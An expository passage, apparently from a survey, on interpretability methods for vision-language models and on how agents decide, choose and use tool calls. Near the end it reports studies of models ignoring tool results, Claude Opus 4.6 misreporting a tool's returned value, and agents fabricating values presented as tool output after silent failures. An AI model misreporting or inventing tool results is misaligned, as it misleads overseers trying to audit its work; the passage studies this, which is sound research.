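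A model with readable tokens can still perform poorly. For example, a token can lie near the word "sign" without encoding the letters on the sign. On a 10-point scale of caption quality, the DINOv2 pairs averaged 4.4 and the other pairs 6.8. *Mind the Heads* (2026) also found severe deficits, especially in reading text, when DINOv2 was a model's only encoder.

### Directions that have no word

All three readings return words, but some visual information, such as "two thirds of the way down, near the left edge", has no obvious vocabulary entry. A single token can also hold several pieces of information at once. When Fan and colleagues shrank objects to fit inside one patch, the model named only six correctly, but for five of those it also got the colour and the number right.

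In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) analyzed visual tokens without using words until the last step. They collected the vectors of all visual tokens from 740 photographs at one layer of a language model and applied independent component analysis. This method looks for axes, or directions in the vector space, such that a token's score on one axis gives as little information as possible about its scores on the others. For each axis, they examined the image patches that produced the 100 highest-scoring tokens. They repeated this for every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B.

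Some axes picked out objects, such as broccoli or zebras, and others picked out a location, such as the upper left of the image, regardless of what was there. A few seemed to follow colour, though the only evidence for this is examples. An axis counted as object-selective if most of its top 100 tokens lay on the same category of object, and as position-selective if the spread of those tokens' coordinates was smaller than one token's patch.

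Object-selective axes were common in the early layers of all three models and rarer in the middle. They became more common again in the late layers of Gemma and LLaVA but not in Qwen, where position-selective axes increased instead. A word-based reading could easily miss that change, making late Qwen tokens seem to lose content when they are organised more by position. The fall in object-selective axes is also ambiguous, because object information spread over several axes would no longer show up on any single one.

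The counts of object-selective axes need some caution because the main analysis used 740 axes for 740 images. An axis could in principle single out one photograph full of zebras and still count as object-selective. This is less worrying because the Qwen trends persisted with 74 axes. However, individual axes can change from one run to the next, so an axis for zebras is not a fixed part of the model.

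### Readable but unused

A match between a visual token and a description shows that two vectors are similar, but not that later layers use whatever makes them similar. Krojer and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not study whether the descriptions affect what the model does.

Fan and colleagues found that about 30% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens are nearly the same in every image and lie far from any text embedding. Deleting these tokens raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Tokens closer to text therefore matter more as a group, but this is indirect evidence of how the model uses them. It does not establish that a token that reads as "clock" causes the model to mention a clock.

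Wrong answers give a more direct test. If a model calls a red traffic light green, either its visual tokens never carried the colour or the model failed to use it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examined such errors about colour, material and shape with a probe built on the logit lens. In the tokens covering the object, the probe checks how the right word, such as "red", ranks against rivals such as "green" and "blue". This is a looser standard than Krojer and colleagues' top five, because "red" can count as present even when thousands of unrelated words rank above it.

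By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Allowing for the probe's own mistakes, the researchers estimated that the shares were at least 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the attention from text tokens to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence, and 12% of the rest.

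## Which component does the visual work

In the errors that Veikherman and colleagues studied, the visual tokens usually held the right colour or material, but the language model failed to use it. These errors fit the simplest account of a vision-language model, in which the encoder does all the visual work and the language model only puts the result into words. However, finding a colour in a token does not show which component put it there. To find out, researchers cut connections inside one component, or swap its activations, and measure how well the rest of the system still works. The results need careful reading because the encoder and the language model can each do part of the other's job.

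### Blocking attention

To carry information between tokens, an attention block gives each token a score for every token it may attend to, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weights = softmax(scores + M)

M is zero for allowed pairs of tokens. Attention knockout sets M to minus infinity for chosen pairs, without changing the model's parameters. This makes the attention weights for those pairs exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow in proportion. If a token attends to three others with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the strongest connection leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

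Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, applied knockout to a task that needs context. A patch of brown fur could belong to the ear, leg or tail of several animals, and often only the surrounding patches settle which. The researchers took 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animal, with labels for 2,840 parts such as a cat's ear or a horse's hoof. They ran the photographs through LLaVA-1.5 and two similar models, all with the same 24-layer CLIP encoder, and applied the logit lens to the visual tokens covering each part. A token's score depends on how high the correct word ranks in the vocabulary:

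score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 32,000, first place scores 1, eighth place 0.80 and hundredth place 0.56. The part gets the score of the highest-scoring token in the region. Without any knockout, the models averaged about 0.8 or higher.

In the encoder, the knockout stopped the part's patches and the rest of the image from exchanging information. In the language model (which the paper calls the decoder), it stopped the part's tokens from attending to earlier image tokens. Blocking attention only in the language model slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's scores, which suggests the encoder had already gathered most of the context. Blocking it in both components lowered the scores severely, although a few parts, such as a person's leg, remained recognisable in isolation.

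Blocking attention only in the encoder left scores much closer to those of the intact model than to those with attention blocked everywhere. The language model had rebuilt most of the missing context from the other image tokens, so the encoder was not doing all the visual processing.

Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention in only the last 6, 12 or 18 of the encoder's 24 layers. With six blocked, the 13-billion-parameter model recovered almost completely. Scores fell as more layers were blocked. With 18 blocked, which left attention intact only in the first six, they were about as low as with all 24 blocked. The context that the language model failed to rebuild therefore probably comes mostly from layers 7 to 18. The researchers conclude instead that the first six layers extract low-level visual features that the language model cannot replace.

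The repair used extra layers of the language model. In the intact 13-billion-parameter model, the score rose in two steps, about 20% and 40% of the way through the language model, and both steps came later as the researchers blocked more of the encoder. Models with 7 billion parameters recovered less, and BakLLaVA, one of the two similar models, did not fully recover even when only six encoder layers were blocked. These scores come from one dataset, and a high rank in the logit lens does not mean the model would name the part in an answer.

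The experiment also shows how removing one component at a time can mislead. Suppose that an intact model scores 0.90, that blocking either component alone gives 0.85, and that blocking both gives 0.50. Adding the two separate losses of 0.05 would predict a joint loss of 0.10, but the actual loss is 0.40. The other 0.30 is lost only when neither component can compensate for the other. A researcher who tested only the encoder, or only the language model, would conclude that attention in that component hardly matters.

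### A weaker backup for spatial order

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar arrangement for the order of objects, but with a much weaker backup. They showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. They then patched in visual tokens from a second image, chosen to swap the left and right position information while keeping each colour in place.

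Patching only the tokens on the squares did not reliably change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but patching the whole strip of image around each square, including the background, switched it immediately. The encoder had spread information about the order of the squares into background tokens, so a search limited to an object's own tokens would miss much of the information about its position.

To see what the language model could do alone, Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about order. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty background. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. Patching only the squares' tokens in the language model's middle layers (11 to 20) now changed the answer, so the language model had formed its own ordering. With pictures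 of real objects instead of squares, accuracy fell to 43%.

Two models with the same basic layout can compute the same property in different components. In Pixtral-12B, the language model seems to construct the order itself, between layers 8 and 17, with little help from the encoder. Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly even before the researchers removed anything.

Cui and colleagues also strengthened the encoder's ordering directions in every visual token of ordinary photographs. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's spatial errors and 40.2% of Gemma 3 4B's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions. These figures are upper bounds, because they used whichever strength worked best for each photograph. When they chose the strength on one set of errors and tested it on another, strengthening the encoder's directions corrected 22 to 38% of errors, compared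 with 0 to 19% for random directions. The encoder's signal still affected the models' answers about natural images, but each test set contained only 21 to 41 errors.

### Two routes to the answer

Visual information also has to reach the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. The last token can attend to the visual tokens directly, or it can attend to the question's tokens after they have taken up the visual information.

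Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested which route models normally use. They paired images that give different answers to the same question, patched activations from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer moved:

restoration = (p_patched − p_original) / (p_other − p_original)

Here p is the probability of the answer that fits the other image. If p is 0.02 in the original run, 0.90 in the other image's run and 0.46 after patching, restoration is (0.46 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.5.

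In the most direct comparison, they patched the question's tokens at every layer so that the text tokens carried information about one image and the visual tokens about another. The table gives the share of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that matched the information in the text tokens.

| Task | Simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Stating how two objects are arranged | 98.0% | 91.4% |
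| Locating one object in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

Recognition uses the direct route, and spatial relations go through the text. The route for location depends on the picture, perhaps because the model must first work out which object the question means in a cluttered photograph. When the prompt listed the possible answers, recognition shifted partly to the text route.

Knockout gives a very different impression. Blocking the last token's attention to the image had no effect on naming shapes and improved the naming of objects in photographs by 1.4 points. Recognition may still normally use this direct route, because the text tokens hold a usable copy of the information that could make up for the block. When Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise and patched in text tokens from a run with the real photograph, the model still named 81.9% of the objects.

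Salazar and colleagues therefore distinguish between the connections a model needs, which knockout tests, and those it ordinarily uses, which patching between two normal runs tests. They suggest that confusing the two explains why earlier knockout studies disagreed about the route. In their own knockouts, blocking the last token's attention to the question also did little damage to spatial answers, possibly because visual information could travel through formatting tokens, which they had not blocked.

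### The causal ledger

Effects measured separately at each layer also rarely sum to the total effect. If patching layer 10 changes an answer by 60% and patching layer 14 also changes it by 60%, the two figures cannot both be shares of one total. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) proposes an accounting method, a "ledger", in which the layers' shares always sum to the whole effect.

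The method starts with two images and a yes-or-no question whose answer differs between them. The model's margin is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". If the margin is +3 for image A and −3 for image B, the total effect of changing the image is 6.

Next, the researchers run the model on image A up to layer k. They then replace all the visual tokens with those from the same layer of image B's run, leave the text tokens unchanged, and let the model finish. Any information about image A that still affects the answer must have reached the text tokens by layer k. If no such information had reached them, the margin would be −3, as for image B, and if all of it had, the margin would stay at +3. Suppose the margin is +1.

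They repeat this in the other direction, starting with image B and switching to the visual tokens of image A, and get −1. The transfer by layer k is the average of the two shifts:

C_k = ½ · ([m(A then B) − m(B)] − [m(B then A) − m(A)])

= ½ · ([1 − (−3)] − [−1 − 3]) = 4

So 4 of the 6 units, or two thirds of the visual effect, have entered the text by layer k. A single layer's contribution is the increase over the layer before it:

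contribution of layer k = C_k − C_(k−1)

If the transfer was 1 after the previous layer, layer k contributes 3, half of the total. Transfer starts at zero and reaches 6 after the last layer, so the layers' contributions add up to 6.

The replacement tokens come from a real image because blank ones give misleading results. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, setting the visual tokens to zero once and letting later layers recompute them lowered accuracy by 35 points more than holding them at zero in every later layer. Holding them at zero removes at least as much information, so the model's reaction to unnatural input must cause much of the accuracy loss when they are zeroed only once.

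Across 256 groups of matched images and questions, the method attributes most of the transfer to very few layers. Two of the 24 layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B account for 83% of the effect, two of the 32 in Qwen3.5-4B account for 71%, and three of the 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B account for 72%.

These shares add up by construction, so their sum is not evidence that they measure anything real. A test with reduced numerical precision gives better evidence. The researchers rounded the activations of visual tokens in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 2 bits across nine layers and then discarded those tokens, which together lowered accuracy by 17.3 points. Restoring full precision in the layer with the largest share recovered 7.6 points. Doing the same in another layer of the same type recovered 2.7, although the rounding errors there were larger. Protecting only the inputs to the keys and values, the vectors through which other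 tokens receive information from the visual ones, was enough to recover 7.2 of the 7.6 points.

### What a fixed order assumes

The shares also depend on the order chosen for adding layers. The ledger lets image A influence the first layer, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and credits each layer with the effect it adds. Any effect that needs two layers together therefore counts entirely towards the later one.

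Suppose layer 5 moves information about a dog's location to the word "dog" in the question, which has no effect by itself, and layer 9 uses that location to retrieve the dog's colour. The ledger assigns the whole effect to layer 9 and none to layer 5, even though layer 9 could not have retrieved the colour without layer 5. Splitting the credit between the two layers would give the same total.

The order seems to matter little for these yes-or-no questions. The researchers ran a second test that exposed the text to the other image's visual tokens in only one layer at a time. The results correlated with the ledger at 0.999 in the smaller Qwen3.5 model and 0.991 in the larger, with the same three layers at the top. The choice of images matters more. When the researchers replaced the matched images with unrelated ones, the top layer's share of the effect in Qwen3.5-4B went from 49% to 47%, but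 the next layer's share fell from 22% to about 13%.

The ledger measures where visual information enters the text, not where the model computed it. A layer can have a large share because it transfers information that the encoder computed or that earlier layers of the language model added to the visual tokens.

### Discarding visual tokens and freezing them

Once transfer is complete, the visual tokens should be unnecessary. The researchers counted transfer as complete when they could show that at most 5% of the effect still depended on the visual tokens, from that layer onward. In Qwen3.5-4B this happened halfway through, before layer 16 (counting from zero). Discarding all visual tokens at that point barely changed accuracy on the yes-or-no questions.

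On the mathematics questions of the MMStar benchmark, the same step lowered the score by 18 points, although by the ledger's measure only 1.3% of the visual effect remained to be transferred on such questions. The two results differ because the ledger covers only the first token of the answer, whereas a model that solves a problem in several written steps can use the image again at each step.

Discarding the visual tokens stops later layers from updating them and stops newly generated tokens from attending to them. To locate the problem, the researchers separated these two effects. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of the mathematics questions.

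| Treatment of visual tokens from layer 16 on | Layers keep updating them | Generated tokens can attend to them | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | 76 |
| Discarded | No | No | 57 |
| Attention from generated tokens blocked | Yes | No | 57 |
| Frozen | No | Yes | 75 |

Freezing the visual tokens as they were at layer 16, while keeping them available, recovers nearly all of the loss. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B had to compare two car fares in a table of ferry prices. With access to the visual tokens, it found $7 and $5. When the researchers blocked the generated tokens from attending to the visual tokens, it returned $3 and $2, which are in the column for bicycles. The car fares had evidently not passed into the text in a usable form.

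The language model's own processing of the visual tokens still matters before that point. Freezing them at layer 8 lowered scores on mathematics and logic questions by 20 to 33 points in the two models tested. Some of that loss may come from giving later layers vectors in a form they were not trained to process. Even so, the loss is hard to explain if the language model only puts the encoder's output into words.

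The language model can also adapt the visual tokens to the question, as long as the question comes before the image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put questions such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" before pictures of simple shapes. They trained a probe on each object's visual tokens to predict whether the question concerned that object. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe's accuracy started near chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. Accuracy stayed at chance when the text before the image only described the objects.

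The model uses this mark. Song and colleagues averaged how an object's tokens differed when the question was about that object and when it was not, then added this average to the tokens of other objects. In one case, the model then counted a blue cross as a second green shape. The intervention changed about 60% of answers to counting questions and nearly all answers to the other types, and it did better than random vectors of the same length. However, it was heavy, spanning 15 layers at a strength tuned for the purpose. It also has no counterpart in LLaVA when the image comes before the question.

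### Important patches outside the object

If the encoder spreads information into the background, the patches that matter most for an answer need not show the object in question. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested this by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to an image, restored one token in one layer of the vision encoder to its clean value, and measured how much of the lost match between image and text returned:

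recovery = (s_patched − s_noisy) / (s_clean − s_noisy)

In CLIP, s is the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". Across 100 examples, a token's recovery and its overlap with a box drawn around the object were almost uncorrelated (0.062). The correlations in six larger models were also weak, between −0.02 and 0.09.

The measure of overlap exaggerates the mismatch. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover, so if the box is as large as 20 patches, a patch entirely inside it scores only 1/20, or 0.05. One of the paper's examples, a token with a recovery of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, could therefore lie wholly within its object. Several other highly ranked tokens are better evidence of a mismatch because they did not overlap the box. The study is preliminary, but its results agree with those of the more careful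 patching by Cui and colleagues. A map of the patches that affect an answer therefore does not show where the object is.

### Transcoder circuits

The methods above can locate information in a token, layer or route, but they do not break the computation into steps. Circuit tracing with transcoders attempts this. A transcoder is a small network that imitates a feed-forward block. It takes the block's input x and predicts its output from a few active features out of a very large set:

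features = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

predicted output = W₂ · features + b₂

A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not what the block did to them. With a transcoder in every layer, researchers can calculate how much one feature adds to another by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight of the link between them. For example, an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2 contribute 0.6. The links form a graph that runs from the image and the prompt to the answer.

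In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) were the first to apply this to a vision-language model, Gemma 3 4B. They gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". When they suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and activated Earth features found with another picture, the later features and the answer changed to Earth. Features that combined visual content with word meaning appeared only from about layer 20 of 34, whereas LatentLens found visual tokens close to related words from the start. Both findings can be true if a visual token's vector lies near a word's while the feed-forward blocks still process the two through separate features.

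The graphs also suggest that some errors come from both the encoder and the language model. Gemma tends to report five fingers when shown a picture of a six-fingered hand. Yang and colleagues attribute this to an encoder that emphasises general features of hands and to circuits in the language model that amplify those features, so that "five" outweighs "six".

Grouping the features into circuits took much manual work, and computing what activates the roughly 1,000 features of one graph took 20 hours on a high-end GPU. The method also holds the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt. A graph can therefore show what passed from an image token to a word but not why the model attended to that token, which is much of what needs explaining in a vision-language model.

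In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) used the same model to trace words in captions back to regions of the image. In their examples, removing the ten patches that the transcoders ranked highest for a word lowered its probability more than removing the ten chosen with sparse autoencoders. As a control, they asked questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" next to an unrelated photograph. Removing the highest-ranked patches changed almost nothing, but the same would be true of any patches, since the answer does not depend on the photograph. A more informative result is that the traced circuits contained hardly any links from the image to the answer.

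They also tried to identify hallucinated answers from the shape of the circuits alone, using measures such as the distance between linked tokens. On 150 answers, the classifier reached a modest AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The features are often hard to name. Only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer responded to exactly one word, and about half responded to between 21 and 100 words. Counting words is too strict a test of clarity, because a clear feature for dogs would respond to both "dog" and "puppy". But 45 features responded to every word in the data, so a traced path can connect a word to the right part of an image through steps that have no clear meaning.

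## Tool calls and the decisions behind them

A tool call moves one step of a computation out of the network. The model writes a request as text, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back as text. Anyone can read the request and the result and, if the tool is a calculator, check the working too. The decision to call a tool, the choice of tool and arguments, and the use of the result all stay inside the model.

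### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks "How many orders did we ship in March?" and the model has access to a company database. Before the model starts generating, software puts a description of each available tool into the prompt. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a name, some documentation, an optional list of parameters and an executable function. The model receives the name, documentation and parameters as text, but never the function itself.

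The model then predicts tokens as usual. It can begin an ordinary answer or a tool call, which many models open with a special marker. If it opens a call, it writes the name of a tool and then the arguments, in this case a query that counts the rows of an orders table with a date in March. The software recognises the call, pauses generation, runs the query and appends the result, say 412, to the text. The model continues from there and writes "You shipped 412 orders in March." In outline:

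call = M(question, descriptions)

result = f(arguments)

answer = M(question, descriptions, call, result)

Making a tool call doesn't change M's weights or add layers, though training may have taught M how and when to write calls. The tool descriptions, the call and the result are added to the input, and the software around the model has to parse calls, run them and return the results. An agent is a model that repeats this process, often with several tools.

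### What the log establishes

The log contains the exact query and the number it returned. Someone checking it might notice that the query uses the order date, although the user asked about shipping. The log doesn't show why this mistake happened. The model may have treated the two dates as equivalent, or the documentation may have described the column badly.

It is harder to establish whether the model used the result, and the strength of the evidence depends on what the model could have produced alone. The model had no other source for the number 412, so finding 412 in the answer is strong evidence that the model copied it. But suppose a model is asked how many seats there are in 23 rows of 47, calls a calculator, receives 1,081 and answers 1,081. Many models can do that multiplication unaided, and such a model could have ignored the calculator's result and produced the same log.

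Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a tool by changing the tool's result and leaving everything else alone, much as activation patching changes an internal vector. If the calculator's result is changed to 1,181 and the answer also becomes 1,181, the answer depends on the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) applies this design to agents. It keeps the prompt, available actions and decoding settings fixed while the tool returns a faithful observation, a misleading one or no evidence. Faithful observations helped the agents, and persistently misleading ones could make them do worse than agents that received no evidence.

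A log with few tool calls can also mislead. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer without help, and they got 98.2% right. When the same questions came with a related but unnecessary tool, accuracy fell to 63.5%. One model, Flash-Lite, called the tool in only 7.8% of these trials, yet its score dropped by 76 points. Most of that drop must have come from offering the tool, since the model rarely called it.

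### The decision to call

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies the internal mechanism that determines whether Qwen3-8B, an open model, calls a tool. The model's first output token shows whether it is calling one. The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept 500 pairs in which the first verb led to a tool call and the second to a text reply. They used 300 pairs to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

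Patching came first. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the "write" prompt and inserted it into the run on the "discuss" prompt. At layer 24, this produced a call in every test pair. They then averaged the difference at that point over the other 300 pairs to get a tool-call vector:

v = average of (h_write − h_discuss)

Adding a vector like this to a model's activations to change its behaviour is called steering. Adding v to the "discuss" prompts produced a call every time, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts prevented every call. The score for the opening marker was 25.11 on "discuss" prompts and 32.28 on "write" prompts, and adding v raised the lower score to 32.50. The share of the normal gap that v accounts for is therefore

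(32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03

Subtracting v gave a similar figure, 1.04.

These results are clean partly because the researchers selected prompts in which one verb determines the decision, so other kinds of prompt are a better test. With its length adjusted, the same vector controlled the decision in all 300 test pairs about web searches, database queries and emails. In long telecom conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding v turned 70.0% of text replies into calls, but subtracting it stopped only 36.7% of calls. Random vectors of the same length changed 0.0% of the text replies and 1.5% of the calls. The vector clearly affects decisions in realistic settings, but the model still made most calls when v was subtracted at normal strength. Either other signals support those calls, or a vector derived from coding prompts captures only part of the relevant state.

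Gong and colleagues found that the prompt creates a strong tendency to call a tool even without the word "write", and that words like "discuss" suppress this tendency. They tested this by removing parts of the prompt. The table gives the average probability that the response opens with a call.

| Contents of the prompt besides the request | Neutral request | Request to analyse or discuss |
|---|---|---|
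| Role instructions, tool descriptions and format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Same, without the format template | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Same, without the tool descriptions | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

When the prompt includes the template that shows how to write a tool call but not the descriptions of the tools, the model almost always makes a call. Including the descriptions makes it more selective. The model may therefore use a tool partly because the prompt included instructions for formatting tool calls.

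Using transcoders, the researchers traced the suppression mainly to feed-forward blocks in layers 21 to 23. Across layers 20 to 23, features more active on "discuss" requests contributed nearly twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of prompt as features more active on "write" requests. Silencing the five strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360, made the model call a tool on 25.5% of "discuss" requests. This is causal evidence that these features suppress tool calls, although the model still made no call on most "discuss" requests.

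The same pattern appeared in all seven models tested, from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families. The vector had the least control in Granite-3.3-8B, where it changed 43% of decisions in new domains. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the model computes the vector from the prompt and the request. They identified an intermediate step in the decision, but not the reasons for the decision, and they did not assess whether the calls were appropriate.

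### Choosing among tools

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied which tool a model picks. For each tool, they averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. The result is that tool's vector. To steer a request from tool a to tool b, they added a multiple α of the difference between the two:

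h′ = h + α(v_b − v_a)

The experiment covered all 210 ordered pairs of 15 invented tools on eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Steering at the last layer switched the call to the target tool in 56 to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Steering with random vectors switched the call in at most three of the 210 pairs.

Many of the failures occurred because steering the last layer at the last prompt token can change only the next token, and four of the tools had names beginning with "get". When a weather request is steered towards "get_news", the model outputs "get" as intended but then completes the name as "get_weather". This steering therefore cannot switch 45 of the 210 pairs. In the three strongest models, it switched 161 to 163 of the remaining 165.

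However, steering might only make the model more likely to write a particular word. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared their steering direction with one built only to raise the score of the target tool's name. The name direction worked at least as well at the last layer, but the steering direction switched more calls in the middle layers of the three models they examined closely. When they removed the parts of the steering direction that affect the tools' names, it kept 92 to 100% of its switches in those middle layers and almost none at the last layer. Steering therefore influences the choice of tool before the model settles on a word. It works less well with real tools, switching 31 to 43% of calls in stored conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

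Reading a signal from a model's activations is weaker evidence than steering or patching them. Wu and colleagues found that the closest tool vector often identifies the tool a request needs, but a separate text encoder that received only the request did about as well. On a benchmark of ten similar tools, the encoder scored 75%, compared with 43 to 77% for the three models' own activations. The signal may therefore reflect only what the request is about.

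The researchers shuffled the list of tools to separate the topic from the choice, and this sometimes changed the model's choice even though the request stayed the same. In Gemma 3 4B, the readout matched the choice made under the current order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times. In Qwen 3 4B the two were tied at 76, and in Llama 3.1 8B the split was 92 to 80, too close to pass the test the researchers had set in advance. The evidence that the readout follows the choice itself is good only for Gemma.

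The same problem affects monitors meant to detect whether a tool is needed. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features recorded just before each step an agent took. The probes were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the raw activations did better, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the autoencoder because people can inspect its features. But the most useful features in GPT-OSS had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which explain little about the need for a tool.

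Setting the ten highest-ranked features to zero in the probe's input reversed 4 of 10 verdicts for GPT-OSS. The model itself ran normally, so the test identifies which features the monitor relies on. As the researchers state, it does not establish that these features cause the model to call a tool.

GPT-OSS failed to make a tool call on 34.2% of steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. In the main test, the probe flagged a similar share (74%) of all steps that required a tool. Its output apparently depends little on whether the model goes on to call one, which suggests that the probe mostly picks up features of the task rather than a need the model has detected but not acted on.

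### Tools with missing or inadequate descriptions

A model never receives the tool's function itself, so it has to choose from the description and whatever it has learned from earlier calls. Hallinan and colleagues built OpaqueToolsBench to test what happens when the description is poor. Some functions are simple but badly documented. Others, such as search engines, are so complex that even their creators can't fully predict their behaviour.

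The benchmark has three environments. The first contains ordinary functions with disguised names and missing documentation. In the second, the model plays chess by choosing an engine to make each move, and the engines differ in ways their descriptions omit. The third requires difficult searches with anonymous tools that each cover part of a document collection.

Models that had descriptions of the functions but no information about their parameters repeatedly called them without arguments and solved none of the tasks. Hallinan and colleagues propose ToolObserver, which lets a model attempt the task and then has a language model rewrite the descriptions based on what happened. This raised the success rate to 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the original documentation. The weights stay the same, so everything the method learns is in text that people can read.

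It worked less well on chess and search. The table gives GPT-5's results in per cent.

| Task and measure | Poor descriptions | After ToolObserver | Full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, engines of different strength: best engine chosen | 24.9 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Chess, engines for different phases: best engine chosen | 23.5 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Search with specialised tools: correct answers | 18.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
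| Search with specialised tools and a full search: correct answers | 21.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

The result for engines of different strength is the most useful for explaining a choice. All the engines accept the same input, so the model has to choose mostly from their descriptions, and with full documentation it always picks the strongest. An earlier method for improving documentation described the second-strongest engine well and the strongest one poorly, and the agent always picked the second-strongest. We can explain that decision largely from the text of the prompt, without looking inside the model.

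Search is harder to explain. With a full search available, ToolObserver recovered only 0.3 of the 6 points that full documentation would have added. A search log contains the query and the documents returned, but not why the engine ranked those documents above others. With such a tool, part of the unexplained computation moves from the language model into the tool.

### When the answer departs from the result

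A model can call the right tool, receive the right result and still give a different answer. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models that write and run Python code while solving mathematics problems. One problem asked for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and gave that as its answer.

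The researchers used a language model to review more than 32,000 cases. In 40 to 60% of wrong answers, the tested model's reasoning contradicted the tool's result, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept its own conclusion. For each pairing of four models with four problem sets, the model had ignored a correct tool result in at least 15% of its wrong answers. These percentages cover only wrong answers, so they do not measure how often models ignore tools overall.

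Some of this loss is avoidable. Xu and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its code by taking the highest probability it gave to any token at each position and calculating the geometric mean. For three positions with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, that is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3)^(1/3) ≈ 0.62

The software inserted an instruction to accept the result if it was above a chosen threshold, or to reconsider if it was below. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

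Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar conflict inside the model. In a test, a tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. The researchers computed an attribution graph, which links features much as the transcoder graphs for Gemma do, and found two competing routes. One ran from the tool's result to a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other ran from the question, where the model had computed the answer before calling the tool, to a feature for numbers ending in 91. The second route prevailed. Features related to deception became active after the model had written 491, but Anthropic attributes the substitution to the earlier computation and not to an intention to deceive.

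In the terms used for ablation, the model had compensated for a faulty tool. It gave the right number but misreported what the tool had returned, which would mislead anyone trying to find the fault. The log is enough to show that the report was false, but finding where 491 came from required the graph.

Models can also rely too much on tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted tool results on questions that the models answered correctly without a tool. On average, the models adopted the corrupted result on 56.4% of these questions with a search tool, 33.5% with a code executor and 26.8% with a sub-agent (another model called as a tool).

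This doesn't necessarily conflict with Xu and colleagues' findings. Their models had often reasoned their way to an answer they could give instead of the tool's. In the overreliance tests, the correct answers came from separate runs without a tool, so the models may not have worked out an answer before they received the corrupted result.

*ToolGate* (2026) forces a vision-language agent to answer just before and just after each tool call. In Qwen3-VL-30B, most calls left the answer unchanged, and calls corrected a wrong answer about as often as they made a right one wrong. In 309 cases the tool was wrong and the model had been right, and the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). A call that leaves the answer unchanged may still be useful, since its result may matter several steps later.

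The log is especially useful when a tool returns nothing usable, because any value in the answer must then come from somewhere else. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built 1,024 such cases in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. When the tool reported an error, no model presented an invented value as the tool's output. When the tool reported success but the value was missing, corrupted or out of date, the rate of such fabrication reached 45.3%. The rate also varied with the prompt, from 10.2% with a neutral prompt to 24.7% with the prompt supplied by CrewAI, a framework for building agents.

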